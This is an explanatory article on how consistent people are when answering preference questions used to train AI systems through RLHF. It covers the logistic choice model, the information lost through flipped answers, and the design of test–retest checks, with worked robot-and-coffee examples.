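# Consistency of human preference judgements and the effect of a fixed task context

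## What a preference question measures and how answers can be inconsistent

A person answering a preference question chooses between two or more behaviours, responses or options. AI developers rely on these questions because people can often tell which of two behaviours is better without knowing how to write a rule for good behaviour. For example, people might compare two chatbot replies to the same prompt or two recordings of a robot's movements. A learning program then uses many such answers to estimate what people value, and the developers train the system to score well on that estimate. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

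People do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Someone who picked one movement on Monday may pick the other on Thursday, and the learning program has no direct way to determine which answer is more reliable. How much this matters, and what a researcher can do about it, depends on why the answer changed.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A person watches recordings of two paths and is asked which is better. Path A is nearly straight, takes 10 seconds and brings the cup within 10 cm of an open laptop. Path B is more roundabout, takes 14 seconds and keeps the cup at least 30 cm from the laptop.

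Each recording shows a trajectory, which *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) defines as a finite sequence of states (where the arm, the cup and everything else are at each moment) and actions (what the robot does next). A reward function R gives every trajectory a number, meant to be higher for behaviour the person prefers. The paper defines R as a weighted sum of features, which for the cup might be the seconds taken, the closest distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights.

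The context is everything in the question except the behaviour being judged. For the robot, it includes which table is used, where the laptop stands and where the cup starts. For a chatbot, it is the prompt. Context and behaviour overlap slightly, because the starting state is also the first entry in the trajectory. Two recordings from different tables can therefore differ in reward even if the robot moved equally well in both.

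### The choice model

To get from rewards to answers, most researchers use the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A. It depends only on the gap between the two rewards and on β, which sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. Researchers usually call β the rationality parameter or rationality coefficient. A high β means little choice noise, which is the randomness in a person's answers.

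If path B is worth 2 units more than path A to this person, she picks B 88% of the time when β = 1, 73% when β = 0.5 and more than 99% when β = 3. At β = 0 she picks each path half the time, whatever the gap in value. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better path approaches 100%. The flip rate ε is the probability that an answer differs from the one she would give most often. It equals 1 / (1 + exp(β|R(A) − R(B)|)), which is 12% for a gap of 2 and β = 1. If the gap is only 0.2, the flip rate is 45%, even though her β is still 1.

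Two arguments support the logistic formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it from a person who perceives the value of each option with a separate random error and chooses the one that seems more valuable. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by showing that, of all the ways a person could choose and still reach a given average reward, this one assumes the least else about her. Neither argument shows that people choose this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other kinds of error give equally plausible models.

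The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of R, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Many researchers therefore leave β out and let the scale of the rewards absorb it. To estimate β separately, they need a known reward function for calibration. Saying that one group of people has a higher β than another is meaningful only if rewards are measured on the same scale for both. The value of β still matters, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating it is particularly harmful. This makes sense, since a program that assumes consistent answers will treat a mistake as a considered judgement.

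Researchers also disagree about what R should stand for. The common assumption is that people judge a recording by the sum of the rewards the robot collects. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge it by regret, meaning how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done from where it started. For example, a robot that starts with the cup hemmed in behind the laptop may do as well as possible and still collect less reward than one that starts with a clear path. In the paper's grid-world task, regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did. The two accounts predict the same preferences when both recordings start in the same state, both run to the end of the task and chance plays no part. The starting state can therefore affect what an answer means as well as how consistently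 people give it.

### One person wavering, many people disagreeing

The formula describes one person's choices, but RLHF datasets usually pool answers from many people, which makes it hard to tell one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models the two separately. It gives each annotator (a person who answers the questions) a separate reward function, then adds noise to their choices. The noise has the most effect when the difference in reward between the options is small.

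If half the annotators always choose the wide path around the laptop and the other half always choose the straight one, the pooled answers look the same as if everyone had chosen at random. A researcher who fits a single reward function to them will conclude that the two paths are about equally good. The agreement figures that language-model developers publish have the same ambiguity. The RLHF survey cites a project in which annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That could be because they had different but stable preferences, because they had similar preferences but answered inconsistently, or some mixture of the two. The direct way to separate these explanations is to ask the same person the same question again.

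Repeating a question cannot reveal that people interpret it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be perfectly consistent even though they are answering different questions. With the cup, one person may read "better" as safer and another as faster.

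### The forms inconsistency takes

The simplest form of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, favoured the same reply about two times in three.

An answer may also change when the two options swap sides. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) defines position bias as a systematic tendency to favour whichever candidate appears in a fixed position, regardless of quality. It tests automated evaluators for this bias by running every comparison in both orders, and the same test works on people. In the choice model, a pull towards the left is a constant b added to β(R(left) − R(right)). If the reward gap multiplied by β is larger than b, the better path still usually wins. If it is smaller, the person will tend to pick whichever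 path is on the left. Her answers will then look very consistent in a retest that keeps the recordings in the same positions, which is a good reason to swap them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined a long delay with a reversed order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is reassuring, though the annotators were rating how similar two replies were, not which they liked. Also, if an answer had changed, the combined test could not have shown whether the delay or the swap was responsible.

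Rewording a question is another way to test consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic case in which people choose differently when the same facts are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". For the robot, a researcher might ask which path it should take or which path it should avoid, and a consistent person should not name the same path in both answers.

Choices can also be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Suppose a third path to the coffee table, C, takes 12 seconds and stays 20 cm clear of the laptop, and the person chooses the path with more clearance unless it is more than 3 seconds slower. A is 4 seconds faster than B, so she chooses A. The other two pairs differ by only 2 seconds each, so she goes by clearance and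 chooses B over C and C over A. She has applied the same rule correctly each time, but no reward function can reproduce her choices, because R(A) would have to exceed R(B), R(B) exceed R(C), and R(C) exceed R(A).

A single circular set of answers is weak evidence that a person's preferences are inconsistent, however. If the person values three paths equally and chooses between each pair by coin toss, the three answers will be circular a quarter of the time. Pooled data can also be circular even when every individual is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) connects this to the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one person ranks the paths A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

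### Why answers change

Some inconsistent answers are slips, as when the person presses the wrong key or looks away just as the cup passes the laptop. A slip has little to do with the reward gap, so even very easy questions get some wrong answers. The RLHF survey describes a model from 2017 in which the person follows the logistic formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the flip rate falls only to 5% on the easiest questions. Slips cancel out if the researcher asks often enough.

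Near-indifference depends entirely on the gap between the two options. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. If a learning program has only narrowed the right speed to somewhere between 0 and 10, it may rate this question as ideal because either answer would halve the range. But no person can answer it reliably, even one with firm views about speed who would choose at once between 2 and 8. Offering a different pair of options would fix this problem, while using more careful annotators would change little.

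Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar choices often have no existing ranking of the options and construct one as they answer, from whatever the question makes prominent. His main evidence is a set of gambling experiments, including one in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. The explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose give more weight to the chance of winning.

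Random error would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and ran experiments intended to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but annotators seldom work under those conditions. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. The other 90% came from the switch between choosing and pricing. Most of these people ranked the options consistently within one format, but much of the ranking depended on the format.

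Slovic also reports an experiment that complicates the account of near-indifference. Participants adjusted pairs of options until they valued both equally, and later chose between the two. The logistic formula predicts that they would choose each option half the time, but they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute. Judging whether a chatbot handled a political argument fairly is very probably complex enough for much of this to apply, but it is an open question whether watching a robot carry a cup is complex enough too.

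Sometimes people have no preference and answer only because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea, the non-attitude, from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers to the most abstract question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, were consistent with a small group holding fixed opinions and most people answering as if at random.

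Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a public set of ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, plausibly because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. They relied heavily on content to sort the cases, treating greetings as things nobody has views about, and they concede that the two categories overlap. The 44 cases were also selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the data as a whole.

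The choice model cannot separate these last cases from indifference. Someone with no view and someone who finds both paths equally good will both answer at random. As the gap between the paths widens, the indifferent person's answers become consistent, while the person without a view keeps guessing. Constructed preferences fall somewhere between. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly treat that as a weak preference for A. They object when the variation follows the wording or the order of presentation, which the system should not learn. Adding parameters to the noise model does not distinguish these two kinds of variation.

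### Evidence from discrete choice experiments

Much of what researchers know about consistent and inconsistent answers comes from a survey method developed outside AI, the discrete choice experiment. Respondents make a series of choices between options described by a few attributes, each set at one of several levels, and the researcher infers from the choices how much each attribute matters to them. According to *Protective Behaviour of Citizens to Transport Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials*, the method is mainstream in marketing, transport and environmental economics, and its use in health has grown very quickly.

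*Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* is a typical case. Patients chose between two hypothetical treatments that differed in how and how often they were taken, the likelihood of remission, steroid use, and the risks of blood clots, serious infections and cancer. The researchers generated 30 choices and split them into three blocks. They also repeated one choice to test whether preferences were stable.

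The mathematics is nearly the same as for the robot. A treatment's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, just as a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the respondent picks the option with the higher value, subject to a random term. *HIV self-testing preferences among adolescent girls and young women* describes that term as covering both factors missing from the model and randomness in people's decisions. The noise estimated from such a survey therefore partly reflects what the researcher left out, and only repeating a question isolates the respondent's own randomness. The material also differs, since a patient reads a short table in which every difference is deliberate, while someone watching a robot sees a moving scene with many details that nobody chose to vary.

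Researchers in reward learning usually treat β as one fixed number. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer. If reliability does vary from question to question, the people who design the questions have some control over it. It would help them to know how many bits of information about the reward function an inconsistent answer loses, how many extra questions are needed to make up the loss, and whether a fixed context reduces the inconsistency. A fixed context can mean a shared environment, in which both paths in a question cross the same table but the next question may use another, or a single environment, in which every question in the study uses the same table. Either may make a comparison easier to judge, but a single environment also limits what the answers can reveal about other tables.

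## How much an inconsistent answer is worth

Suppose the learning program has two hypotheses about the person watching the coffee robot. Either she cares mainly about the laptop and prefers path B, or she cares mainly about speed and prefers path A. The program gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. If she always picks the path she prefers, one answer is enough to identify the correct hypothesis. If she sometimes picks the other path, her answer only changes the probabilities, by an amount that depends on how often she does so.

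Information theory measures the shift through entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a set of possibilities. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward function:

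Information gain = H(reward) − E[H(reward | answer)]

E stands for the average over the answers she might give. To see where the information is lost, Bıyık and colleagues rewrite this in terms of the answer:

Information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

The two versions of the formula are equal because we can add up the joint uncertainty about the reward and the answer in two ways. We can start with the uncertainty about the reward and add the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reward is known, or start with the uncertainty about the answer and add the uncertainty about the reward that remains once the answer is known. Setting the two sums equal and subtracting both remaining uncertainties from each side leaves the first version on one side and the second on the other.

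H(answer) is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. E[H(answer | reward)] is how unpredictable her answer would still be to someone who knew her reward function exactly. A good question makes the first large and the second small. If the robot shows her the same recording twice, the program cannot predict which copy she will pick, and knowing her reward function would not help, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it shows her path B beside a path that empties the cup over the laptop, she answers reliably, but the program could already predict her answer, so the gain is again about zero. Asking her to choose between path A and path B gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit if she always chooses the same one.

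A choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They compare such choices with demonstrations, where the person steers the robot herself. A demonstration is usually far more informative. But in simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when the person was noisy (low β), even though β was the same for both. A person who acts almost at random has many uninformative movements to choose from in a demonstration, whereas a researcher can pick two informative options for a comparison.

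### The cost of a flip

When a question splits the hypotheses evenly and the flip rate ε is the same under all of them, the program assigns each answer a probability of 1/2, so H(answer) is 1 bit whatever ε is. The person's uncertainty is H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), so the answer is worth 1 − H(ε) bits. This assumes that the answer she gives most often is the one that fits her reward function, which is not always true.

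| Flip rate ε | Bits per answer | Answers that equal one perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | about 34 |

The share of information lost is much larger than the flip rate. A person who flips one answer in ten is right 90% of the time, but her answers carry only about half the information of perfect ones. Even a flip rate of 1% loses 8% of a bit per answer. This is because the program cannot identify which answers she flipped, so it has to discount all of them. When the flip rate is near 0.5, the information in each answer is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the flip rate and 0.5, and cutting the rate from 0.4 to 0.3 makes each answer carry about four times as much information.

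In the choice model, the flip rate depends on β and the reward gap. If path B is worth 2 units more than path A under one hypothesis and 2 units less under the other, the answer yields 0.16 bits at β = 0.5, 0.47 bits at β = 1 and 0.98 bits at β = 3. A study with noisy annotators can therefore need several times as many questions as one with steady annotators to learn the same thing.

The last column of the table is an average over many different questions. Asking one question 34 times still leaves some doubt about its answer. At ε = 0.4, the majority of 33 answers to the same question is wrong about 12% of the time.

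### Updating on one answer

The program uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities after each answer. Suppose the person picks path B and ε = 0.1. Someone who cares mainly about the laptop picks B with probability 0.9, and someone who cares mainly about speed picks it with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by the starting probability of one half gives 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing these by their total, 0.5, gives a 90% probability that she cares mainly about the laptop and a 10% probability that she cares mainly about speed. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, which is the gain of 0.53 in the table.

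With ε = 0.3, the same answer moves the program only to 70% and 30%, and 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain.

Several answers are easier to combine using odds. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of the laptop hypothesis by (1 − ε)/ε, and each choice of A divides them by the same number. That factor is 9 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.3 when ε = 0.3. Two choices of B in a row from the steadier person raise the probability of the laptop hypothesis past 95% (to 98.8%), while the noisier person has to choose B four times in a row (96.7%). If either person chooses B once and A once, the two answers cancel and the program's probability returns to one half.

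### Asking again or asking something new

A researcher who can collect three answers at ε = 0.2 could ask the same question three times. All three answers agree 52% of the time, and the program then assigns a 98.5% probability to the preference they indicate. The other 48% of the time they split two to one, and the probability for the majority answer is 80%, the same as after a single answer. On average, the three answers yield about 0.59 bits. Recording only the majority reduces this to about 0.52 bits, because it doesn't distinguish unanimous results from split ones.

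Three new questions can yield up to 0.83 bits, three times the 0.28 from a single answer. They reach that maximum only if each question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. For the robot, one question might ask her to choose between clearance and speed, another between a level cup and speed, and a third between a smooth motion and a short one, provided that her answer to one doesn't help predict her answers to the others. Repeating the same question yields less because the program can partly predict each answer from the earlier ones. The first asking yields 0.28 bits, the second 0.18 and the third 0.13. If a yes/no question splits the hypotheses evenly, the total from repeating it cannot exceed 1 bit, however often the researcher asks it.

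More bits are not always more useful, though. The three new questions give three answers that are each right 80% of the time, whereas repeating one question three times gives a majority answer that is right 90% of the time. If all that matters is whether the robot should keep away from the laptop, the repeats are the better use of her time, unless the researcher can find other pairs of paths that test the same trade-off.

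Researchers who collect labels for training examples face the same choice. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, prove that with a fixed budget it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples several times, as long as the workers' quality is above a threshold. Their method trains a classifier on the single labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the classifier, reweights the labels and trains again. The method worked well on image collections with simulated noisy workers and on one with real crowdsourced labels. They also cite earlier work in which repeated labelling was worthwhile when worker quality was low or new examples were expensive to obtain.

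*ActiveLab* (2023) makes a stronger case for repeat labels. Its experiment compared a procedure that could only label new examples with one that could also send old examples back for another label. The option to relabel gave equal or better accuracy at every noise level, with a larger advantage for noisier annotators, and relabelling appeared vital when more than 20% of the labels were wrong. This conflicts with Khetan and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because they assume an unlimited supply of new examples, while the experiment in *ActiveLab* had a pool of 1,500 and an algorithm that chose which old labels to check. Repeats also help a program that treats every label as correct more than one that already discounts unreliable labels, because the first will fit any mistakes that repeats don't remove. Neither study is about preferences, and both deal with labels that have a correct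 answer and come from several workers.

### Errors that come back every time

The arithmetic for repeats assumes that each flip is independent, as when the person presses the wrong key. At ε = 0.2, the majority of three answers is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five 6%, and the majority of nine 2%, and the error rate approaches zero as repeats are added.

The flip rate does not detect stable errors. Suppose the camera angle in the recording of path A makes the gap between the cup and the laptop look wider than it is. Someone who cares about the laptop may then choose A every time she is asked. Her flip rate on this question would be zero, so the table would assign a full bit to each answer, even though every answer favours the wrong hypothesis.

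Most people probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a stable error makes a person's usual answer wrong on 10% of questions, and she also flips 10% of her answers at random. A single answer is then wrong 18% of the time. Repeating the question can reduce this to 10% but no lower, so one question can never yield more than 0.53 bits.

Repeating a question can even make matters worse, because most learning programs treat the answers as independent. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues explicitly assume that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's reward weights, which lets the program multiply the probabilities of the answers. If a program that assumes ε = 0.2 receives the same stable mistake three times, it calculates odds of 64 to 1 in favour of the wrong path.

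*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) models annotation errors as rare, independent events and concludes that repeated relabelling is guaranteed to reduce the noise. It also treats asking one annotator several times as equivalent to asking several annotators, which is convenient for projects that can afford only one expert. Both conclusions follow from the model, but the equivalence is doubtful for people, because one person's repeated errors may not be independent. A person who misjudged a distance because of the camera angle will probably misjudge it again, while a colleague might not. When the question is about preferences, the colleague may also want something different.

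Correcting a stable error requires changing whatever causes it. Position bias is the simplest case. Suppose path B is better by 1 (β times the reward gap), but the person has a bias of 2 towards whichever recording is on the left. With B on the right, she chooses it only 27% of the time, and if the researcher asks nine times this way, the majority favours A in 93% of cases. With B on the left, she chooses it 95% of the time. Showing each arrangement equally often gives an average of 61% for B, a weak signal that correctly favours B.

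New questions help in a similar way when the error comes from a particular recording, because other recordings have different faults that tend to cancel out, but not when the same fault affects the whole study. For example, if every camera makes distances look larger, the program will underestimate how much she cares about clearance, no matter how many pairs she judges.

### Assuming the wrong β

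So far the program has used the person's true flip rate. Suppose instead that she flips 30% of her answers but the program assumes 10%. After one answer, it assigns a probability of 90% to the hypothesis she chose, when it should assign 70%. Log loss, a standard score for such predictions, is −log₂ of the probability the program gives to the truth. It starts at 1 bit, since both hypotheses are equally likely. One answer lowers it to 0.88 bits on average if the program uses the right flip rate, but raises it to 1.10 with the wrong one, which is worse than ignoring her answer.

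The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If she flips 10% of her answers and the program assumes 30%, the average log loss falls to 0.64 instead of the 0.47 it could have reached, so the program still learns, but more slowly than it should.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains this asymmetry with three propositions. If the person never makes a mistake, her true reward function fits her answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the program assumes. As the assumed β rises, the program concentrates probability on fewer reward functions. If she does make a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β. With a reward gap of 2, the program assigns a wrong answer a probability of 12% if it assumes β = 1, but only 0.25% if it assumes β = 3, so at the higher value one mistake is enough to nearly rule out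 her true reward function. The paper advises researchers who cannot estimate β well to underestimate it rather than overestimate it.

When the simulated person followed the choice model, a β estimated from twenty answers (five for each of four known reward functions) worked about as well as the true value. When she had a systematic bias, fitting β improved learning about her if she was short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not if she was too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, a program with an exact model of the bias often did much better. In the paper's study with seven people, fitting β helped when they steered an agent with slippery controls, but it made little difference with their comparisons, which were already nearly perfect.

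In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report worse results from treating bias as noise. They simulated people with various biases and had a program infer what these people wanted from their behaviour. When the program assumed only logistic noise, its conclusions could be worse than its starting beliefs. It usually did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. However, the program used a fixed β of 10, whereas *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* fitted β to the data, so some of the error may have come from assuming too little noise. Both papers tested these biases mainly on simulated actions, so how much they affect answers to preference questions is uncertain.

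### What wavering reveals about strength

The one advantage of noise is that it indicates how strong a preference is. In the choice model, people waver more when the options are closer in value, so the program can estimate the strength from how often they give each answer. Two perfectly consistent people would both choose path B every time, even if it were 0.2 units better for one and 2 units better for the other, so the program could not use this question to distinguish them.

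*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this. The program is given the β of each of several people, draws two options at random and selects whom to ask. When it is very uncertain which option is better, the person with the highest β gives the most informative answer. When the better option is fairly certain but the size of the gap is not, a noisier person, with a lower β, gives a more informative answer.

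An answer can reveal more about the size of a preference when the person is moderately consistent than when they are very noisy or very consistent. Suppose a person is known to prefer path B, and the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3 units. One answer then provides roughly 0.003 bits of information about the size of the gap at β = 0.1, 0.13 bits at β = 1 and 0.003 bits at β = 10. For either gap, the person answers nearly at random at β = 0.1 and nearly always chooses B at β = 10.

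Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 people whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing whom to ask this way produced more accurate rewards than always asking the most consistent person. The best β fell as the program learned more. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) extends the idea to programs that incur a penalty for each question and must decide when to stop asking and use what they have learned.

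Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this by constructing decisions between two actions in which a perfectly rational person behaves the same way under every possible reward function, while a noisy person's choice probabilities identify the reward function completely. However, a single answer does not reveal those probabilities. At β = 1, the person chooses B 55% of the time if the gap is 0.2 units and 60% of the time if it is 0.4 units, and telling these cases apart with 95% reliability would take roughly a thousand independent answers.

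The advantage also depends on the researcher being unable to choose a better question. In the example with a gap of 0.5 or 3 units, the researcher could slow path B down enough to lower its value by 1.5 units, if the program already has the value this person places on a second. A perfectly consistent person would then switch to A if the gap had been 0.5 and stay with B if it had been 3. That answer gives a full bit of information, compared with 0.13 bits from the noisy person. Barnett and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so noise can add more information than it would in a study where the researcher designs each pair.

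Not every kind of inconsistency carries this information. If a person presses the wrong key 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the rate of flips does not measure how much she prefers one path. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the program is given each person's β. Without β, it cannot distinguish a weak preference from a careless annotator.

### Choices with uncertain outcomes

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people's decisions can reveal more about their preferences when the outcome is uncertain. The result sounds similar, but the uncertainty is about what will happen in the world. The people in their model always make the same decision given the same evidence.

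Suppose the person has to decide whether the robot should turn back, knowing only the probability that the cup will spill on the laptop. Let c be how bad it is for her to turn the robot back needlessly, and 1 − c how bad a spill is. Her best rule is to turn the robot back whenever the probability of a spill is at least c. If she turns it back at 12% but not at 8%, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If the probability is always 0 or 100%, she will let the robot carry on at 0 and turn it back at 100% whatever c is, so nobody can infer from her choices how she weighs the two mistakes.

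Laidlaw and Russell also calculate that an observer needs at most ln(2/δ)/(pt) decisions to find c to within t with an error probability of at most δ, where p measures how often the cases fall close to her threshold. If the probabilities of a spill are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

Laidlaw and Russell set the logistic model aside because it cannot represent systematic mistakes. Their example is an emergency doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a suspected heart attack. An observer who knows which evidence the doctor uses can still recover c from about as many decisions as before, but one who does not know may need many more. The results depend on people minimising their expected loss, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not.

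None of this makes a flipped answer more valuable. If a person decided at random whether to turn back, her threshold would be harder to find. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty can conflict, because the cases that reveal most about c are those close to the threshold, where she values turning back and carrying on almost equally and is most likely to waver.

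## How to run a test–retest check

The calculations so far took the flip rate as given, but in practice a researcher has to estimate it. The direct way is a test–retest check, in which the researcher asks the same people some of the questions again and counts how often each person gives the same answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes three kinds of reliability from the methodologist Krippendorff: stability (a person repeats their answers), reproducibility (different people agree) and accuracy (the answers match a known standard). A retest measures stability. It also takes time and money, and longer sessions make people careless and tired, so repeating too many questions adds noise.

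Few researchers run a test–retest check. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on natural language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

### Which questions to repeat

The repeated questions should be a random sample of all the questions in the study. People flip more often when the options are close in value, so repeating only hard pairs will overestimate the flip rate for the whole study, and repeating only easy pairs will underestimate it. Abercrombie and colleagues repeated only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. This suited their aim of finding out why annotators disagree, but they probably measured lower agreement than a random sample would have given.

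A small random sample can still contain too few hard pairs by chance. For the coffee robot, the researcher could group the pairs by how much the two paths differ in time and clearance, draw some at random from each group, and weight each group's result by its share of the pairs in the study. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a related method, in which each annotator's three repeats covered at least three levels of similarity between the replies.

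The position of a question in the session matters too, because people get steadier with practice. In the experiments in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the vast majority of people made at most one mistaken choice by the fifth time they saw the same set of menus, without being told which choices were mistakes. Some experimental economists therefore ignore people's early choices. In a preference study, a few practice questions and a different random order for each person keep early inconsistency from distorting the estimate.

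### How long to wait

If people are asked again too soon, they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated an early survey question at the end of the survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions later, and asked people to reproduce their earlier answer. Sixty per cent managed it, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so because of memory, while the rest would have given the same answer anyway. Recall was no worse after longer gaps within the survey, or among people who spent a minute judging the grammar of sentences, a task designed to interfere with memory.

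People who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2, so a person who remembers nothing repeats 68% of her answers. If she remembers and copies one answer in five, she repeats 74%. The researcher will then estimate that the flip rate is 0.15 and that each answer carries 0.39 bits of information instead of 0.28.

How long people remember their earlier answers is uncertain. An earlier Dutch experiment, which Schwarz and colleagues partly replicated, found that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they were on other topics. Those estimates excluded people who had given extreme answers, and these people remembered their answers better. For health questionnaires, another experiment found no significant difference in retest reliability between a gap of two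 days and one of two weeks. None of these studies used pairs of recordings or chatbot replies, which people may find easier or harder to remember than survey questions. Still, a gap of several days filled with similar comparisons seems much safer than a repeat in the same session, although most of the papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review that gave enough detail used a same-session repeat.

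A long gap has the opposite problem, because people may change their minds. Someone who spills coffee on her laptop between the two sessions will probably care more about clearance in the second. Two papers in the review varied the gap, one between one week and a month and the other between a few minutes and a few days. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew. Fading memory and changing judgements would each produce that result, so a single retest is not enough to tell them apart.

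A design with repeats both within and between sessions can separate error from change. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, where only random error makes her answers differ, but may change from one block to the next. Suppose annotators repeat 82% of their answers within a session and 68% between sessions. The first figure corresponds to a flip rate ε of 0.1. If q is the probability that a person's usual answer has changed by the second session, then

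agreement between sessions = (1 − q)(ε² + (1 − ε)²) + q · 2ε(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1 this becomes 0.68 = 0.82(1 − q) + 0.18q, so q is about 22%. The annotators were fairly careful but had changed their minds about one question in five. Someone who had only the 68% would have estimated a flip rate of 0.2 and wrongly concluded that they were careless. Memory inflates agreement most within a session, so this method tends to underestimate ε and overestimate q. Placing the within-session repeats far apart reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

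### Hiding earlier answers and swapping sides

The second session should not show the first session's answers. Schwarz and colleagues cite social psychology research in which about half the participants strongly preferred to be consistent. Such people would probably copy an earlier answer if they could see it. It also helps not to present the second session as a test of consistency.

The two options should swap sides in some of the repeats. In the position-bias example above, path B is better by 1 but the person has a bias of 2 towards the recording on the left. She chooses the same path about 76% of the time if every repeat keeps the original arrangement, which looks reasonably consistent, but only 29% of the time if every repeat swaps the sides, because she usually chooses the recording on the left.

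Swapping the sides of the replies in a random half of the repeats is better than swapping them in all or none, because the difference between the two halves then measures the position bias. Swapping is worthwhile even though the bias is sometimes absent, because it takes almost no effort and researchers cannot tell beforehand whether their annotators have the bias. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), for example, found no sign that its annotators favoured the first or the second reply (p = 0.59).

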